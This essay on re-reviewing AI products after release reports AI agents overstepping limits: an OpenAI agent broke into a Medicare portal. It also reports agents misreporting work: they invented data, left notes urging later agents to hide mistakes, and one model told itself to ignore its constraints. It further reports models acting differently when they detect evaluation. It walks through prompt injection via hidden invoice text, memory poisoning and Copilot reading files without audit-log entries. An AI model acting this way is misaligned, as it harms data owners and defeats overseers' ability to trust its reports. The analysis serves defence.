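A review before release covers a product as it is when reviewers examine it. A better review could have caught failures that were already visible at launch, like Bard's. Other failures appear later, because the developer replaces the model, the product gains a tool or memory, or customers find a use nobody planned for.

A company that builds on another developer's model may have to switch models often. Anthropic has recently released new ones about every two months, so an agent that always runs on the latest could use six different models in a year. Memory also changes a product, but less visibly. Microsoft now sells a version of Copilot that remembers facts about its users across conversations. Two colleagues' identical assistants could behave differently after six months, and no reviewer will have tested either one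 with those memories.

Customers can change a product's risk without changing its software. A letting agency might take an AI agent built to handle invoices and use it to chase tenants for rent. The agent's mistakes could then lead to a tenant losing their home, which is the kind of harm that sensitive-use reviewers look for.

### An agent that gains permission to send email

Suppose a software company sells an agent to accounts departments. In the first version, the agent reads incoming emails and drafts replies, and a member of staff sends them. The company then lets the agent send the replies itself, without changing the model. (The company and the figures are invented.)

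The main danger is a planted instruction, such as hidden text in an emailed invoice telling the agent to reply with the firm's customer list. In the company's tests, the agent follows such instructions 1% of the time. Attackers send the company's customers a total of 400 such emails a month.

| | Agent only drafts replies | Agent sends replies |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions a month | 400 | 400 |
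| Instructions the agent follows | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that staff stop the reply | 95% | None |
| Expected leaks | One every five months | Four a month |

Leaks become 20 times as common, although a model card would give the same 1% for both versions. A reviewer may have been right to approve the first version, but the company can learn very little about the second from that approval. The true difference could be larger, because attackers have more reason to target an agent that can send them something.

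Ordinary mistakes also become more serious when an agent can send emails as well as draft them. Staff can quickly correct a draft addressed to the wrong Mr Chen, but nobody can remove the email from a stranger's inbox once the agent has sent it.

Memory would make this worse, because a planted email could tell the agent to copy an outside address into every later reply. Microsoft calls this kind of attack memory poisoning. If the agent sends 30 replies a day and nobody notices for 20 working days, a single attack exposes 600 messages. Microsoft's researchers have found similar attempts on websites, where the links behind some "summarize with AI" buttons contain hidden instructions telling the user's assistant to favour certain products in future.

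The company therefore needs to review the sending version as a new product. It could test whether the agent picks the right recipients, let it send only to people who have already corresponded with the customer, and require approval for attachments. Microsoft lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may use and under what conditions. These rules can hold even when planted text has fooled the model, if separate software enforces them.

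### Surveillance on Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform for mass surveillance. The unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired an outside law firm to investigate.

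On 25 September Brad Smith told staff that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled certain ministry subscriptions, including the cloud storage and AI services that a unit within the ministry had been using. It continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

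A product review would not have revealed any of this, because the danger came from who the customer was and what it stored. A reviewer who examined Azure's storage service would have found a system that keeps files safe, whether they are hospital records or intercepted calls.

Microsoft would also have had trouble detecting how the ministry used its products through monitoring. The company said its investigation relied on business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not look at the ministry's content because it had promised customers privacy. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access. The promise is reasonable, since few hospitals would use a cloud service whose owner read their files, but it means Microsoft may have to learn about some of the worst uses of its products from journalists.

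Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology once, and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. That question is somewhat different from whether the military was storing recorded calls, so a company could answer it honestly and still miss the recordings.

A review of the customer's project might have had a better chance. When an intelligence agency wants an unusual amount of storage along with AI services, a supplier has good reason to ask what it plans to store. Microsoft reviews some projects for particular customers, and mass surveillance seems to meet its human rights criterion. But no sensitive-use review of this project appears to be public, and the agency might not have answered the questions truthfully.

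Disabling the services also had limits. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, several weeks before Microsoft acted.

### OpenAI's agents in training

Some agents have done damage before any customer could use them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during OpenAI's internal experiments, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

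Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that case from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

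| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

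OpenAI found the breach by reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The evidence had been in those records for up to 54 days. The company took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, and sent the message to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

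In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions from Australian lawmakers in October, and that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident.

OpenAI had begun to report such behaviour more regularly by then. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, came with reports on six cases from the previous six months. In some of them, agents invented data, used public websites to share files without permission, or left notes encouraging later agents to hide mistakes. During one training run, a model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints 27 times, according to Forlini's *In transparency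 push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

All six cases happened during training or evaluation. OpenAI admitted that it had lacked a systematic way to report such findings, which had made its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Researchers and journalists had sometimes reported incidents first. The company also said it did not believe the AI industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). In October it disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

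These reports are voluntary, so nobody outside OpenAI knows what it has left out. They are still useful evidence about when to review a model. A review just before launch would have come too late to protect Services Australia, because the agent reached the agency's website during OpenAI's own training and testing. A company also needs a review before it gives an unfinished model access to the internet, and someone has to read the logs while the tests are running.

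### Reviewing a product again

Microsoft releases many products in phases, including Copilot Cowork. It tested its Ask Microsoft web agent on gradually larger groups of customers so that it could pause or reverse the changes. This works well for faults that show up quickly, but less well for those that develop slowly. A six-week preview won't show whether people come to depend emotionally on a chatbot over a year, or what an agent does with memory built up over many months.

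The next safeguard is to repeat the review when something important changes. The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard does not fully require this. Teams must update a product's public documentation when its functions change, but the rule on impact assessments lists only new intended uses, new release stages and the yearly update. If a team gave an agent that handles invoices permission to send email, it could argue that the intended use had not changed. It would then have to update the public documentation but could leave the impact assessment until the next yearly update. Microsoft may have closed this gap in its 2026 redesign, which has separate requirements for agents.

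A better rule would list the changes that always trigger another review, including a new model, a new tool or permission, memory, access to more sensitive data, a new group of users, and the removal of a human approval step. Reviewers couldn't examine every change in full, but much of the work can be automated. Microsoft has released a tool called RAMPART that turns the faults found in red teaming into tests a developer can run again after each change.

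For the accounts agent, the company could rerun its planted-instruction test whenever it changes the model, and call in reviewers if the failure rate rises above 1%. Giving the agent permission to send email would need a new review even if the test results were perfect. The automatic tests would find only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to test for, so reviewers would still need to look for new ones.

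Microsoft's 2022 Standard also requires teams to check their systems every year against the definitions of sensitive and restricted uses. This helps because the definitions can change while the product stays the same, as they did when Microsoft banned more uses in 2024. The check can also catch a series of small changes, none of which seemed to need a review by itself. But it is far too slow to be the main protection for an agent. If the accounts agent leaked data four times a month, it could do so 48 times before the next check.

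### Monitoring and incident response

Once a product is in use, the developer can look for problems in its logs and in complaints. In 2025 Microsoft adopted incident response playbooks on 13 topics, which set out procedures for its security, product and legal teams to follow when an AI product goes wrong. Staff practise them in exercises. The Microsoft Security Response Center received more than 11,000 reports that year, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The Center classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as harm derived from AI. Microsoft doesn't say how long the cases took to resolve, which would be a better measure than these figures of whether the playbooks help.

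In one case, outside researchers found a gap in the monitoring itself. An attacker could use Copilot to reach files without leaving an entry in the Unified Audit Log, the central record of what users and administrators do in Microsoft 365. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read the client list, and an employer who later checked the log would have found no record of it.

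Microsoft had recorded the activity in a second logging system. It searched more than 90 million security logs for customers who might have been affected, found no evidence of harm or confirmed exploitation, and fixed the fault. The second system was a sensible precaution, because the company could hardly have investigated without it. But an empty log can mean either that nothing happened or that the log is broken, and in this case outsiders discovered that it was broken. Logs therefore need testing before release, like any other safeguard. A tester could have Copilot open 100 files in different ways and check that 100 entries appear.

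A company also has to be able to withdraw a product. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators block or delete individual agents. The plan should specify who can do this at any hour and what happens to the agent's unfinished tasks. The company should also keep the previous version ready, because customers may depend on the product by then. For example, a hospital that uses an assistant to reply to patients would still have to answer them if the assistant were suddenly withdrawn.

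The Medicare case suggests that the plan should also list whom to tell and how. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A phone call to the agency's security team would probably have saved most of that time, though it would not have shortened the preceding 83 days.

### Should monitoring replace review before release?

There is a serious case for spending less effort on reviews before release and more on monitoring. Users do things no tester would think of, and an agent may get a new model or tool before reviewers finish examining the old one. Test results may also mislead. Microsoft's researchers found that some reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation, and were more likely to comply with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical or free of consequences. Better laboratory tests may reduce this problem but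 are unlikely to remove it.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) makes a milder version of this argument, that organisations need to see what their systems are doing and intervene when necessary, "not just assess them before deployment". Microsoft is keeping its pre-release reviews and adding monitoring to them.

Replacing reviews entirely with monitoring would be a mistake, mainly because some harms are irreversible. A company can learn from monitoring that its agent has sent a customer list to a criminal, but only after the criminal has it. If the company took as long to notice as OpenAI may have taken with Medicare, the accounts agent would leak about seven times before anyone noticed. Monitoring works much better for a chatbot that is slightly too wordy, because the first thousand users lose very little before the company finds out.

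Other harms never appear in the company's logs. Suppose a health chatbot tells a man with a blood clot that he has probably strained a muscle, and he thanks it and closes the app. The log shows a short, friendly conversation. If he dies a week later, nobody at the company is likely to connect his death to that conversation. A job applicant whom an AI tool wrongly rejects may not know that the employer used one. The developer of a model that people download and run themselves may have no logs at all.

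Some of OpenAI's agents left notes about concealing mistakes, so a monitoring system that relies on an agent's own account of its work could miss the behaviour it is meant to find. Records of what the agent did, such as the emails it sent and the files it opened, are harder to fake if the logging works.

The company's incentives also change at launch. Before release, a product team usually has to show that its product is safe enough. Afterwards, someone who wants to withdraw it has to show that it is dangerous, and paying customers may complain if it disappears. Weak evidence that would have delayed a launch by a week may not be enough to withdraw a popular product.

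Monitoring should therefore replace review before release only where the company can see the harm quickly and undo it. Reviewers can increase the number of such cases by requiring changes to the product before release. For example, they could require the accounts agent to hold each email for ten minutes, so that someone warned about a suspicious recipient has time to cancel the message. If nobody watches for warnings at night, the agent should send emails only during office hours.
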